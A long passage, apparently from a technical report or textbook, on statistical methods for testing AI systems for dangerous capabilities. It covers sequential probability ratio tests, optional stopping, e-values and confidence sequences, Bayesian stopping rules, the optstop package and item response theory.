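Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no other test with error probabilities as low as those of a given SPRT needs fewer trials on average at either rate. Even a test that takes longer on dangerous systems can't finish sooner on safe ones, on average, without making more errors.

The theorem requires that the trials be independent and have the same success rate, that the hypotheses be two exact rates, and that A be below 1 and B above it. The comparison uses the SPRT's actual error probabilities, so an SPRT with a 4.3% false alarm rate can take longer than another test with an 8% rate.

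The number of trials the SPRT saves over a fixed-length test varies from case to case. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Sequential probability ratio test* gives an average saving of 50% or more in many cases. In *AgentAssay*, Bhardwaj (2026) used an SPRT to check whether changes to an AI agent had made it worse, and reports 78% fewer trials across three scenarios.

The SPRT shortens testing less when the system rarely succeeds. In the example, the smallest fixed test that meets both error limits has 46 trials and allows one success. The SPRT with Wald's limits uses 55% fewer trials on average if the success rate is 10%, but only 18% fewer if it is 1%. Two early successes can be enough to identify a dangerous system, but clearing a safe one takes many failures because each failure raises L by only 10%.

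### Why no stopping rule can clear a system on fewer clean trials

The zero-success test's minimum of 29 trials without a success also applies to rules far more elaborate than the SPRT. Any rule that clears a system after n straight failures has a probability of at least (1 − p0)^n of clearing a system whose success rate equals the threshold p0. To give the same confidence as the fixed test, the rule therefore needs n to be at least as large.

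A record that includes a success cannot justify earlier clearance either, provided the rule never counts a success in favour of clearance. Choosing the stopping point at random does not help. If testing sometimes ends in clearance after fewer than 29 failures, it must run longer at other times, and the average stays above 28.

The argument shows that Wald's limits can clear a system too early. Suppose an evaluator sets the safe rate at 0% and keeps B at 18. Any success sends L to zero, and each failure multiplies it by 1/0.9, so the evaluator clears a system after 28 straight failures, one fewer than the minimum. With B at 20, the number is 29, and the SPRT becomes the ordinary zero-success test, stopped at the first success.

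The SPRT needs 31 failures to clear a system with no successes, two more than the minimum, because it also clears some systems that have succeeded at least once. Clearing systems with no successes uses 3.8 percentage points of the 5% permitted for false clearance, and clearing systems with successes uses the rest. The fixed test runs 46 trials on every system in case a safe one has an unlucky success, whereas the SPRT finishes after 31 trials for 73% of systems with a 1% success rate.

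This helps to interpret a claim by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, who propose the SPRT for negative capability claims. They report that it gives the same guarantees as a fixed test with up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is truly absent. The saving depends heavily on the fixed test and the two rates in the comparison:

| Comparison | Fixed test | SPRT average | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
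| Safe rate 1%, limits α = 5% and β = 10% | 46 | 38 | 18% |
| The same, but the system never succeeds | 46 | 31 | 33% |
| Safe rate 1%, both errors at most 5% (B = 20, A = 0.1) | 61 | 39 | 36% |
| Safe rate 5%, limits α = 5% and β = 10% | about 240 | about 142 | about 40% |

The last row uses a bell-curve approximation for the fixed test and Wald's formula for the SPRT. A 40% saving is realistic when the safe rate is close to the threshold, but it is not possible in the first row. Wald's formula gave an average of 33 trials there, and no test with the same error limits can have a lower average, so the saving is at most 28%. Even if the system never succeeds, the minimum of 29 trials limits the saving to 37%.

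The SPRT takes longer on average than the 29-trial zero-success test, but it cuts the false alarm rate for a system with a 1% success rate from 25% to about 4%. The 40% saving does not apply to the number of clean trials the zero-success test needs to clear a system.

### When the true rate lies between the two hypotheses

The error limits still hold if a system's true success rate is above 10% or below 1%, because the SPRT clears systems even less often above 10% than at 10%, and flags them even less often below 1% than at 1%. But the optimality result doesn't cover the rates in between. At a success rate of about 4%, the effects of successes and failures on the logarithm of L cancel out on average, so it has no tendency to rise or fall.

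In the example, the average test length peaks at about 44 trials, near a success rate of 3%. This is still under 46, but individual tests can run much longer. At a 3% success rate, 37% of tests go beyond 46 trials and about 1% go beyond 150. An evaluator who has booked expert graders for a week may not be able to accommodate such long tests.

With stricter error limits, even the SPRT's average number of trials can exceed the fixed test's. Novikov, Novikov and Farkhshatov (2021), in *A computational approach to the Kiefer-Weiss problem*, compared tests of a 5% rate against a 15% rate. With both error probabilities at 0.5%, the fixed test takes 224 trials, while the SPRT averages 229 when the true rate is about 9%. According to the survey *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), early stopping also saves little when two language models perform similarly, and the evaluator may have to run almost the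 whole benchmark.

One remedy is truncation, or fixing a maximum number of trials in advance. The evaluator must also decide beforehand what happens to a system that reaches the maximum without a verdict. Bhardwaj's framework has a third verdict, "inconclusive", for tests with too little evidence. In a test for dangerous capabilities, an inconclusive result should count as a failure to clear. If the evaluator instead stopped the SPRT at 46 trials and cleared every undecided system that had one success, the probability of false clearance would rise to 6.4%.

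Suppose the evaluator limits the test to 56 trials and flags every system not cleared by then. Clearance now requires either 31 straight failures or one success and 55 failures, so the test can end with a flag at the second success. Stopping when the remaining trials cannot change the verdict is called curtailment. It leaves the error probabilities unchanged, and evaluators can apply it to fixed tests too.

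| Test | False clearance at 10% | False alarm at 1% | Average trials at 1% | At 3% | At 10% | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 4.8% | 7.8% | 46 | 46 | 46 | 46 |
| Fixed, with curtailment | 4.8% | 7.8% | 44 | 38 | 19 | 46 |
| SPRT, Wald's limits | 5.0% | 4.3% | 38 | 44 | 21 | none |
| SPRT, lower limit raised to 0.165 | 4.8% | 8.9% | 35 | 36 | 16 | none |
| SPRT, Wald's limits, truncated at 56 | 4.7% | 9.5% | 35 | 34 | 18 | 56 |

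The truncated test looks like the best choice for most evaluators. It meets both error limits, never takes more than 56 trials, and averages 35 or fewer at all three rates. Curtailing the fixed test is even simpler, but it saves only two trials on a safe system.

An evaluator can also design the test for the worst case from the start. The Kiefer–Weiss problem is to find the test whose longest average length, across all possible success rates, is as short as possible. Gary Lorden's approximate solution, described in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, uses a third success rate between the dangerous and safe rates. The evaluator runs two ratio tests at once, one comparing this intermediate rate with the dangerous rate and the other comparing it with the safe rate. The first test to reach its limit rules out either the dangerous or the safe rate, and the evaluator accepts the other.

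Novikov and colleagues calculate the exact solution for success-or-failure trials by working backwards. At the last permitted trial, the test must accept one hypothesis or the other. One trial earlier, the computer compares the expected loss from each verdict with the expected loss from running one more trial and then making the best final choice, counting the extra trial itself as a loss. It repeats this for every possible count of successes at each earlier trial, back to the start. Under the resulting limits, a verdict requires less evidence as the trials go on, as *Fading Boundaries* (2020) also describes.

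For rates of 5% and 15%, with both error probabilities at 5%, Novikov and colleagues report that a fixed-length test needs 93 trials. At the least favourable rate, about 8%, the SPRT averages 72 trials but needs 269 or more in 1% of cases. The Kiefer–Weiss test averages 65 and never exceeds 182. They caution against reading too much into performance at that rate, because either verdict is then about equally likely and the test is no more useful than a coin toss. Length still matters in a dangerous-capability test, however, because the evaluator has to pay for the trials whether or not the verdict is informative.

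### Setting the limits when one error is worse

The usual error rates of 5% and 10% are conventions. The MIT notes instead base the test on the cost of each trial, the loss from each kind of error, and the probability of each hypothesis before testing. If a single trial costs more than any error could, it is best to run no trials. If trials cost little, the evaluator should continue until the expected loss from a wrong verdict is small compared with the cost of reducing it further.

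This leads to an approximate formula for α. Let d be the initial probability that the system has the dangerous rate and s the probability that it has the safe one. Let c be the cost of a trial, C the loss from a false clearance, and m the average rise in ln L per trial on a safe system, which is 0.0713 in the example. A stricter α lowers the expected loss from false clearance, d × C × α, but raises the expected cost of clearing safe systems, which is roughly s × c × ln(1/α)/m. The total is smallest at

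α = (s × c) / (d × C × m).

Suppose a trial costs $80, a false clearance costs $1 million, a false alarm costs $10,000, and the two hypotheses start out equally likely. The formula gives an α of about 0.11%, and the corresponding formula for β gives 5.5%. So the evaluator should make the limit on false clearances about fifty times stricter than the limit on false alarms. The ratio is fifty, although a false clearance costs a hundred times as much, because ln L moves twice as fast on dangerous systems as on safe ones.

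Lowering α is fairly cheap. With B at 1/α, the evaluator needs 72 straight failures instead of 32, which costs an extra $3,200 but reduces the expected loss from false clearance from about $23,000 to less than $600. Each further tenfold cut in α adds only about 24 failures.

The weak point is the initial probability. A developer who believes the system has only a 1% chance of being dangerous would get an α of about 11% from the same costs. If the developer sets this probability, one who is more confident that the system is safe can justify testing it less, so a regulator may prefer to set α directly.

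Even a well-chosen α may not limit errors if the evaluator departs from the planned stopping rule. Real tests can also end because money runs out or a release date arrives. Brannath and Fischer (2026) explain in *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* that if an SPRT has B at 1/α and no lower limit, the evaluator may stop at any time, for any reason, and the probability of having wrongly cleared the system is still at most α.

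## Guarantees that hold whenever testing stops

An ordinary confidence interval, unlike an SPRT with no lower limit, loses its guarantee if the evaluator can stop at any time. Its 95% coverage applies to an interval calculated once, after a number of trials the evaluator fixed in advance. An evaluator who recalculates the interval after every trial and stops when it looks good will be wrong far more than 5% of the time.

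### How repeated checks raise the error rate

In 1969, the statisticians Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated how often a true null hypothesis would be wrongly rejected at least once if it were tested at the 5% level after every new observation. The table gives their figures as reported by Ludbrook in *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation* (2003) and, for 1,000 tests, by the online textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis*.

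| Tests so far | Chance of at least one false rejection, bell-curve measurements | The same, success-or-failure trials with a true rate of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 19.4% | 5.5% |
| 20 | 24.8% | 10.7% |
| 50 | 32.0% | 17.1% |
| 100 | 37.4% | 22.7% |
| 1,000 | 53.0% | not given |

Success-or-failure trials have a lower error rate at first because their results are coarse. For instance, fewer than six trials can never reject a 50% rate at the 5% level. But the error rate keeps growing, and it reached about 26% after 150 trials in a simulation in Statistics in Seattle's *Weekend at Bernoulli's* (2014). *Always Valid Inference* (2015), a paper on experiments that compare two versions of a website, points out that the error rate reaches 100% if the experimenter can keep collecting data forever.

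The same thing happens at the low success rates that matter for dangerous capabilities. Suppose the threshold p0 is 1%, and an evaluator recalculates the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound after every trial and clears the system as soon as the bound falls below 1%. The evaluator can first clear the system at trial 299 if it has had no successes, at trial 473 if it has had one, at 628 with two, at 773 with three and at 913 with four. Any one of these checks alone would clear a system with a 1% success rate less than 5% of the time, but the chance that at least one of them clears it within 1,000 trials is about 12%.

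Medical researchers limit the error from repeated looks at their data by planning the looks and making the test at each one stricter. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* describes the two-page note that brought this idea to clinicians. McPherson showed that ten unadjusted looks raise a 5% error rate to nearly 20%, and that testing at the 1.07% level each time brings it back to 5%. A later method called alpha spending lets researchers change the number and timing of looks during the study, but according to *Sequential Analysis*, the decision to take a look must not depend on the results so far. That condition is hard to meet in AI testing, where evaluators often see each result as it arrives and may stop because of it. They need an anytime-valid guarantee, which holds however often they check and whenever they stop.

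### Evidence as winnings from a bet

An e-value is a nonnegative number, calculated from data, whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. A large e-value is therefore evidence against the null hypothesis. E-values are easiest to understand as the winnings from a bet.

A bookmaker who believes that a system succeeds in 1% of trials and offers fair odds would pay 1/0.99 dollars, or about $1.01, per dollar bet on failure if a trial fails, and $100 per dollar bet on success if it succeeds. An evaluator who suspects that the true success rate is lower starts with $1 and bets all their money on every trial, putting a fraction q on success and the rest on failure. A failure then multiplies their money by (1 − q)/0.99, and a success multiplies it by q/0.01.

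If the system's success rate really is 1%, the average multiplier is

0.99 × (1 − q)/0.99 + 0.01 × q/0.01 = 1,

so no choice of q makes a profit on average. If the rate is above 1% and q is below 1%, the evaluator loses money on average. Only a success rate below 1% lets them expect a profit, so their winnings measure the evidence that the system is below the threshold.

The multiplier from each trial is an e-value, and the running total is an e-process. An e-process is a measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 at every stopping time if the null hypothesis is true. Wald's likelihood ratio L is an example, with q set to the safe rate. Brannath and Fischer explain that each multiplier only needs an expected value of at most 1 given everything that came before. The evaluator can therefore change q during the test, using earlier results or outside information, as long as they fix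 it before the trial where it is used.

How likely is a bettor to turn $1 into $20 at fair odds? Suppose the chance were 6%. The bettor could plan to walk away on reaching $20 and would then finish with at least 0.06 × $20 = $1.20 on average. Fair odds make that impossible, so the chance is at most 5%. The general result is Ville's inequality: if the null hypothesis is true, then for any c above 0,

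P(the e-process ever reaches c) ≤ 1/c.

An evaluator who clears a system only when the total reaches 1/α therefore keeps the probability of false clearance at or below α. For a single e-value calculated at one moment, the same limit follows from Markov's inequality. Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Bayes, E-values, and Testing*, stress that Ville's inequality covers every moment at once, so the evaluator can monitor the total continuously.

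In *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, Patra and Jha (2026) simulated studies of two groups with no true difference, looking at the data 100 times. Stopping at the first ordinary p-value below 0.05 gave false positives in 37.6% of studies, while a procedure based on e-values gave them in 2.2%.

A valid bet can still be useless. An evaluator who always stakes 1% on success and 99% on failure will keep exactly $1 forever, so they will never clear any system, whether dangerous or safe.

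### Choosing a bet for a 1% threshold

The simplest bet is to put everything on failure each time, which amounts to the zero-success test. The total reaches $20 after 299 straight failures, and a single success leaves the evaluator with nothing to bet.

Suppose the evaluator instead bets as if the true success rate were 0.2%. Each failure multiplies the money by 0.998/0.99 = 1.0081, and the total reaches $20 after 373 straight failures. A success now divides the money by five, and it takes about 200 more failures to recover the loss. The table compares the total trials needed under several bets with those needed for a test whose length and permitted number of successes the evaluator fixed in advance.

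| Successes | Fixed test | Everything on failure | Bet on 0.1% | Bet on 0.2% | Bet on 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 299 | 332 | 373 | 595 |
| 1 | 473 | never | 587 | 574 | 734 |
| 2 | 628 | never | 842 | 775 | 872 |
| 3 | 773 | never | 1,098 | 976 | 1,011 |

The 0.2% bet takes 21% to 26% more trials than the fixed test in every row, but the evaluator does not have to choose a row before starting. A system at the threshold has only a 2.4% chance of failing 373 times in a row. As with the SPRT, requiring the extra failures leaves room within the 5% limit for clearing systems that have succeeded at least once.

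The best bet depends on the system's true failure rate. If the true rate is 0.2% and the evaluator bets on 0.2%, Wald's formula gives an average of about 620 trials to clearance. Staking everything on seeing no failures would be faster when it works, but it would clear such a system only 55% of the time. If the true rate is above about 0.5% but still below the threshold, the 0.2% bet tends to lose money, and the evaluator may never clear the system.

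An evaluator who is unsure which bet to use can split the initial dollar between them, because an average of e-processes is itself an e-process. If 50 cents goes to betting everything on failure and 50 cents to the 0.2% bet, clearance takes 326 straight failures, or 660 trials if one succeeds. That is 47 fewer trials than the 0.2% bet alone needs when there are no successes, and 86 more when there is one.

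An e-process is also useful when testing ends too soon. Suppose a release date arrives after 250 straight failures, when the 0.2% bet has reached $7.48. The evaluator cannot clear the system at the 5% level, but they can publish the total, and a regulator can continue from there with its own trials. Another 123 straight failures would bring the total to the required $20. Extending an ordinary test this way would require a correction.

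Brannath and Fischer note that an evaluator may choose α after seeing the result. A total of $7.48 would support a claim at the 13% level. The guarantee is then that the expected loss is at most 1, where a wrong claim at level α counts as a loss of 1/α. This is a weaker guarantee than a fixed 5% limit on false clearance, so a regulator with a set α should not accept it as a substitute.

Keeping the option to continue can make a test stricter than its error limit requires. A test that must end by a set date can use up its whole permitted error by making a last bet that leaves either nothing or exactly $20. An evaluator who wants to be able to continue has to keep some money back. If they then stop anyway, part of the permitted error goes unused, as in Patra and Jha's simulation, where the error rate was 2.2% against a limit of 5%.

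The odds protect against false clearance only if a system at the threshold has at least a 1% chance of success on every trial, whatever happened on earlier trials. Repeated attempts at one task can break this condition, because the evaluator could keep winning bets on a task the system never solves. Each bet should therefore be on a new task drawn at random, unless the evaluator adjusts the odds to account for how they chose the task.

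The success rate can change during testing, but this weakens the conclusion. If the evaluator finds a better elicitation method halfway through, a total of $20 shows only that the rate was below 1% for at least part of the test. Most of the money may have come from failures under the weaker method. To make a claim about the stronger method, the evaluator should start again with $1.

### From tests to confidence sequences

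To get a range of success rates instead of testing one threshold, an evaluator can imagine a separate bettor against every possible rate, each starting with $1. After each trial, the evaluator rules out any rate whose bettor has ever reached $20 and keeps the others, a method called inverting the tests. The bettor against the true rate has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, so there is at least a 95% chance that the evaluator never rules out the true rate. The resulting series of intervals is called a confidence sequence.

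*Design-Based Confidence Sequences* (2022), which traces the idea to work by Darling and Robbins in 1967, sets out how it differs from an ordinary interval. If I_n is the interval after n trials, ordinary 95% intervals satisfy

P(I_n contains p) ≥ 95%, for each n separately,

while a confidence sequence satisfies

P(I_n contains p for every n) ≥ 95%.

The width of the intervals depends on how the bettors bet. Suppose each bettor bets as if the true rate were a fifth of the rate they are betting against. After 299 straight failures, the upper bound is 1.2%, compared with 1.0% for the ordinary interval, and it reaches 1.0% after 373. If every bettor instead spreads their money evenly over all rates from 0% to 100%, the upper bound is 2.9% after 299 straight failures and reaches 1.0% after 984. Spreading the money evenly is reasonable when nothing is known about the system, but it wastes most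 of the money on rates that a few dozen failures would rule out. An evaluator who uses general-purpose software for confidence sequences should therefore check how the software distributes the bets.

Because the guarantee covers all the intervals together, the evaluator can keep the lowest upper bound so far. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) notes that ordinary intervals combined this way have no coverage guarantee. But the lowest bound does not rise when later results count against it. If a system fails 373 times and then succeeds three times in a row, the 1% bound still formally holds, even though the evaluator's $20 has dropped to 16 cents. A published result should include the evaluator's current total as well as the lowest bound.

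### The Bayesian case for ignoring the stopping rule

Bayesian statisticians argue, more radically, that the stopping rule should make no difference. They start with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible success rates before testing, and update it with the results to get a posterior. The update uses the likelihood, the probability of the results at each possible success rate p, which for k successes in n trials is proportional to p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k). A rule that stops on the basis of past results multiplies the likelihood by the same factor at every value of p, so the factor cancels out of the posterior. The posterior therefore depends on the trial results and not on why the evaluator stopped, which is known as the stopping rule principle.

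The principle has strong intuitive appeal. Suppose two evaluators each watch the same system fail 299 times. The first had planned exactly 299 trials, while the second was checking after every trial and would have continued after a success. By the classical account, the first can reject a 1% success rate at the 5% level and the second cannot. The only difference is what the second evaluator would have done if the results had been different, which may not be written down and which even the evaluator may not know.

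A posterior also gives the probability that the system being tested is dangerous, which the error rate α does not. If money runs out or a server fails, a Bayesian does not need to work out how the interruption affects the error rate, provided that the interruption gives no further information about the system.

Simulations support the principle that Bayesian odds remain accurate under optional stopping. *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians* (de Heide and Grünwald, 2017) describes one by the psychologist Jeffrey Rouder. He generated 20,000 sets of data under each of two hypotheses and stopped each run when the odds reached 10 to 1 either way, or after 25 observations. Optional stopping had no visible effect on the accuracy of the final odds: among runs that ended with odds of about 3.5 to 1 for a hypothesis, that hypothesis had produced about 3.5 times as many as the other.

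### How long-run errors depend on the prior

De Heide and Grünwald accept that result but dispute how much it proves. Rouder drew the unknown quantities in the simulation from the same prior that the analysis used. Most Bayesians instead use a default prior, chosen for convenience, that does not describe the cases they will meet. De Heide and Grünwald therefore propose a stricter check, which is to hold the unknown quantity at one plausible value and see whether the odds are still accurate. With default priors, they often are not once the experimenter can choose when to stop. Some default priors do not add up to a finite total probability, so nobody can draw from them to run Rouder's simulation. De Heide and Grünwald conclude that only people who believe their prior enough to accept bets on it can fully ignore the stopping rule.

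Suppose an evaluator starts with a prior that treats all success rates from 0% to 100% as equally likely, and clears a system once the posterior probability that its rate is 1% or more falls to about 5%. Clearance then takes 298 straight failures, 472 trials with one success, or 627 with two. Each of these stopping points comes only one trial earlier than with the ordinary bound checked after every trial, so a system with a rate of exactly 1% has the same 12% chance of being wrongly cleared within 1,000 trials.

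The 5% posterior probability is still correct on average over systems whose success rates are drawn uniformly from 0% to 100%, but the success rates of real systems may be distributed very differently. If half of them have a success rate of 1% and half 0.2%, this rule clears about 12% of the first group and 97% of the second within 1,000 trials. About 11% of the cleared systems are then at the 1% threshold, roughly twice the 5% posterior probability.

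A different default prior gives a much worse result. Suppose the evaluator thinks the rate is equally likely to be above or below 1%, and spreads each half of the probability evenly over its range. This may sound more neutral than the first prior, which gave rates below 1% a probability of only 1%. But after 17 straight failures, the posterior probability that the rate is below 1% passes 95%, even though a system with a rate of exactly 1% fails 17 times in a row 84% of the time. The evidence looks strong because, under this prior, most dangerous systems are very capable, and 17 failures effectively rule out a system that succeeds half the time.

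Polson and colleagues give the mathematical reason. The Bayes factor, the ratio by which the data change the odds between two hypotheses, has an expected value of 1 when averaged over the prior for the null hypothesis. Its expected value can exceed 1 at some success rates within the null hypothesis, so Ville's inequality may not apply to a system at the threshold. In the example, 17 failures give a Bayes factor of nearly 20. At a 1% success rate, an e-process would reach that value at most about 5% of the time.

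A Bayesian can fix this by comparing low success rates with a rate of exactly 1% instead of with the whole range above it. The resulting Bayes factor is an e-process, and its prior over low rates serves the same purpose as splitting money between bets. A poor prior then increases the number of trials needed but not the probability of false clearance. This seems better for a safety decision, especially if the developer chooses the prior.

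### optstop: stopping when the estimate is precise

AISI has built a Bayesian stopping rule into optstop, a software package for testing language models. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents the package, which works with the institute's evaluation tools and complements HiBayES, an earlier framework for analysing results after testing. Both tools use hierarchical models, in which each task has its own success rate but results on one task inform the estimates for others.

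optstop stops when a credible interval, a range that contains the true value with a stated posterior probability, is narrow enough. It applies this rule at two levels. It stops repeating a single task once the interval for that task is narrower than one limit, and it stops testing a model on the whole group of tasks once the interval for the average is narrower than another. In the main experiment, the intervals had 97% posterior probability and the limit was five percentage points, or about 2.5 points either side of the estimate. If an interval stops shrinking before it reaches the limit, a fallback rule can end testing anyway.

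Pilditch recognises that a rule based on width can stop too early when successes are rare, because a run of failures narrows the interval even though a success might soon follow. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the interval's width by a caution factor of five before comparing it with the limit, so the actual width must fall below one percentage point. If all tasks shared one success rate and the prior were uniform, 68 straight failures would be enough to stop testing without the factor, and 348 with it.

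The main validation of optstop had nine cells, combining three types of score (success or failure, ordered grades and continuous scores) with three levels of performance. Each cell had about 200 tasks with ten trials of each. Pilditch ran all 2,000 or so trials in each cell and recorded where optstop would have stopped. It would have skipped between 57% and 97% of the trials, averaging 81%, and between 59% and 84% for success-or-failure scores. The scores at the stopping point differed from the scores on all trials by an average of 0.6 percentage points and at most 2.2.

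These savings are large, but they depend on how many trials were planned. Ten trials per task is generous when repeated runs often give the same result. Pilditch also calculated how a fixed test would do if it ended at the same trial counts as optstop. For success-or-failure scores, its average came within 1.7 percentage points of the score from all planned trials. Much of the saving therefore comes from planning more trials than the desired precision required. The evaluator could not have known a suitable length beforehand, and optstop's advantage is that it finds one during testing.

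The results provide little evidence about rare dangerous capabilities. The lowest success rate in the main experiment was about 5%, for GPT-3.5 Turbo on hard mathematics problems, where optstop would have stopped after 318 trials. The caution factor applies only below 1%, so it was never applied.

Pilditch tested the caution factor separately in an appendix, using simulated data with success rates of 1%, 5%, 10% and 15%. In the 1% case, the data had an actual success rate of 0.65%. Without the caution factor, testing stopped after 120 trials with an estimate of 2.7%, about four times the actual rate. With the default factor of five, it stopped after 910 trials with an estimate of 0.8%. With factors of 10 and 50, testing used between 1,590 and 1,920 of the 2,000 trials with little gain in accuracy, and often left the decision to the less predictable fallback rule.

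This is good evidence that the factor delays stopping once it is active. But in this test Pilditch set it to activate when the estimated success rate was below 10%, and the package's default is 1%. The estimate after 120 trials was 2.7%, so if optstop compares that estimate with the trigger, a run with the default settings would also have stopped at 120 trials. Evaluators looking for rare successes should raise the trigger or test the default on artificial data with the success rates they care about.

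A narrow interval may also contain the true value less often than its label suggests. In another simulation, with between 20 and 100 tasks and ten trials of each, 94% credible intervals contained the true average only about 80% of the time for success rates between 10% and 90%, even without early stopping. Pilditch states that optstop guarantees an interval's width, not its long-run coverage. In a separate check, the intervals at the stopping point contained the full-run estimate in all 90 reorderings of the success-or-failure and continuous data, but that estimate may differ from the true success rate.

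The model also cannot support a claim that the average success rate is below 0.25%, because it sets that as the minimum rate for every task to keep the calculation stable. For a system that never succeeds, the estimate is therefore too high, which errs on the safe side, but the method cannot be used for a threshold of 0.1%.

optstop is therefore well suited to describing how a model performs on an ordinary benchmark. To clear a model for a dangerous capability, an evaluator could run an e-process on the same trials at no extra testing cost, betting only on the first attempt at each task. The validation's 200 tasks would be too few for a 1% threshold. Even if the model failed every first attempt and the evaluator staked everything on failure, the total would reach only $7.46. Clearing the model would take at least 99 more tasks, however many times the evaluator had repeated the first 200.

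## Ability and difficulty: item response theory for AI systems

The tests described so far treat the tasks in a pool as interchangeable, so a failure on the easiest task counts as much as a failure on the hardest. Item response theory (IRT) places systems and tasks on one scale, which lets an evaluator use results on some tasks to predict success on others. To do this, the evaluator has to know how difficult each task is and assume that a particular curve links ability and difficulty to the probability of success.

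### Difficulty, discrimination and guessing

IRT calls each task an item. Its simplest version, the one-parameter logistic (1PL) or Rasch model, gives each test-taker an ability θ and each item a difficulty b. The success rate depends only on the gap between them:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b))).

A system whose ability equals an item's difficulty succeeds on that item half the time. Ability and difficulty are both measured in logits, and each additional logit of ability multiplies the odds of success by e, about 2.7.

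The two-parameter model (2PL) adds discrimination, a, which determines how sharply success rises with ability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

The three-parameter model (3PL) adds a guessing rate, c, which is the probability that a test-taker with very low ability answers correctly. For a question with four options, c is about 25%.

p = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

The slope of the curve at θ = b is a(1 − c)/4 (*Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks*, 2018). The table shows success rates on an item of difficulty 1.

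| Ability θ | 1PL | 2PL, a = 2 | 3PL, a = 2, c = 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 12% | 2% | 26% |
| 0 | 27% | 12% | 34% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 63% |
| 2 | 73% | 88% | 91% |
| 3 | 88% | 98% | 99% |

The choice of curve affects what a score means. Under the 1PL, the number of successes on a fixed set of items contains all the information about ability, so a system that passes only the three hardest items gets the same ability estimate as one that passes only the three easiest. Under the 2PL, successes on highly discriminating items count for more, so two systems with the same accuracy can get different ability estimates, as Jo and Wilson point out.

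The choice between the 1PL and 2PL may matter little for ranking systems. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, fitted both to results on SWE-bench Verified, the set of software-repair tasks. The 2PL fitted better, but the two sets of ability estimates correlated at 0.995. The choice matters more for predicting success on tasks far above a system's ability. In the table, the two models' predictions agree at 50% but differ sixfold at an ability of −1.

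### Why an item tells most when success is near 50%

Fisher information measures how much an item's result can be expected to narrow the estimate of ability. Under the 2PL it is

I(θ) = a² × p × (1 − p).

Information from independent trials adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total. The product p(1 − p) is largest when p is 50%, because the result is then hardest to predict. A success on a very hard item would reveal a lot but is rare.

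Under the standard method, Heron, the hypothetical cyber agent, succeeds on 90% of known flaws, 30% of new flaws and 2% of network takeovers. If every item has a discrimination of 1, estimating Heron's ability with a standard error of 0.3 logits takes 45 trials on items that it passes half the time, 53 on new flaws, 124 on known flaws and 567 on network takeovers.

Doubling an item's discrimination quadruples its information. Guessing reduces the information, because the evaluator can't tell skill from luck. For the item in the table, at an ability of 0, a guessing rate of 25% cuts the information from 0.42 to 0.11.

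*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) fitted the 2PL to six safety benchmarks, including WMDP-Bio, a test of knowledge relevant to biological weapons. On WMDP-Bio and two others, most items provided little information at the median system's ability, and a few highly discriminating items provided most of the total. If the capability threshold is much higher than the median, information near the threshold matters more, and an item that nearly every current system fails can be highly informative there.

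### Estimating difficulty from earlier test-takers

Calibration means estimating item parameters from earlier test-takers' results. The evaluator records the results in a table with a row for each system and a column for each item, and software searches for the abilities and difficulties that make these results most probable. *Learning*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, describes a version for the Rasch model in which the software raises a system's ability estimate if the system succeeded more often than predicted, and raises an item's difficulty estimate if systems failed it more often than predicted. The software repeats these steps until the predicted totals match the observed ones.

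Adding the same constant to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the success rates unchanged, so the evaluator has to choose a zero point, usually the average system's ability. An ability of 1.5 is therefore meaningful only relative to the systems used for calibration. Once the difficulties are known, the evaluator can estimate a new system's ability from any selection of items, which makes computerized adaptive testing possible.

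Tests of people often have thousands of test-takers and far fewer items, while tests of AI have far more items than models. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) describe *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* as the largest study of this kind on safety benchmarks. It covered 192 language models and 5,255 items. The number of independent test-takers was lower than 192, since 36 of the models belong to Alibaba's Qwen family and may share strengths and weaknesses.

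*Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) examined the problems caused by having few test-takers, comparing four estimation methods on results simulated under 18,000 conditions based on six benchmarks. Classical methods could become too slow for large benchmarks. Faster methods could give unreliable item parameters and rankings when there were few systems or their abilities did not follow a bell curve. Bulut reports that the study found item parameters were estimated poorly with 30 test-takers, a realistic number for an expensive agent benchmark.

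The problem is worst for the items an evaluator most wants to use. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their systems in half, calibrated the items separately on each half, and picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first half. In the second half, these items kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench, two sets of harmful requests, because many of the first estimates were high by chance. Adding priors that pull extreme estimates towards typical values raised the figures to 68% and 76%. An adaptive test that favours items with high estimated discrimination will therefore appear more precise than it is, unless the evaluator re-estimates those items on other systems.

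*Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) describes a parameter-recovery study, which an evaluator can use to check whether there is enough data. The evaluator treats the fitted parameters as true, simulates new results from them, refits the model, and compares the new estimates with the originals. Bulut ran a similar check on simulated leaderboards with roughly 27 to 54 runs each, and the estimated difficulties correlated at 0.96 with the true ones. This is more encouraging than the result with 30 test-takers, probably in part because Bulut estimated only each task's difficulty and not its discrimination. But a recovery study assumes that the fitted curve is correct, so it can show that there is too little data but not that the curve is wrong.

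### Items that every earlier system failed

If every system fails an item, its difficulty has no finite maximum-likelihood estimate, because raising the difficulty always makes the observed failures more probable. Such items are common in hard benchmarks. All 166 runs that Bulut analysed failed the same 27 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) deliberately include proof tasks that no current system solves.

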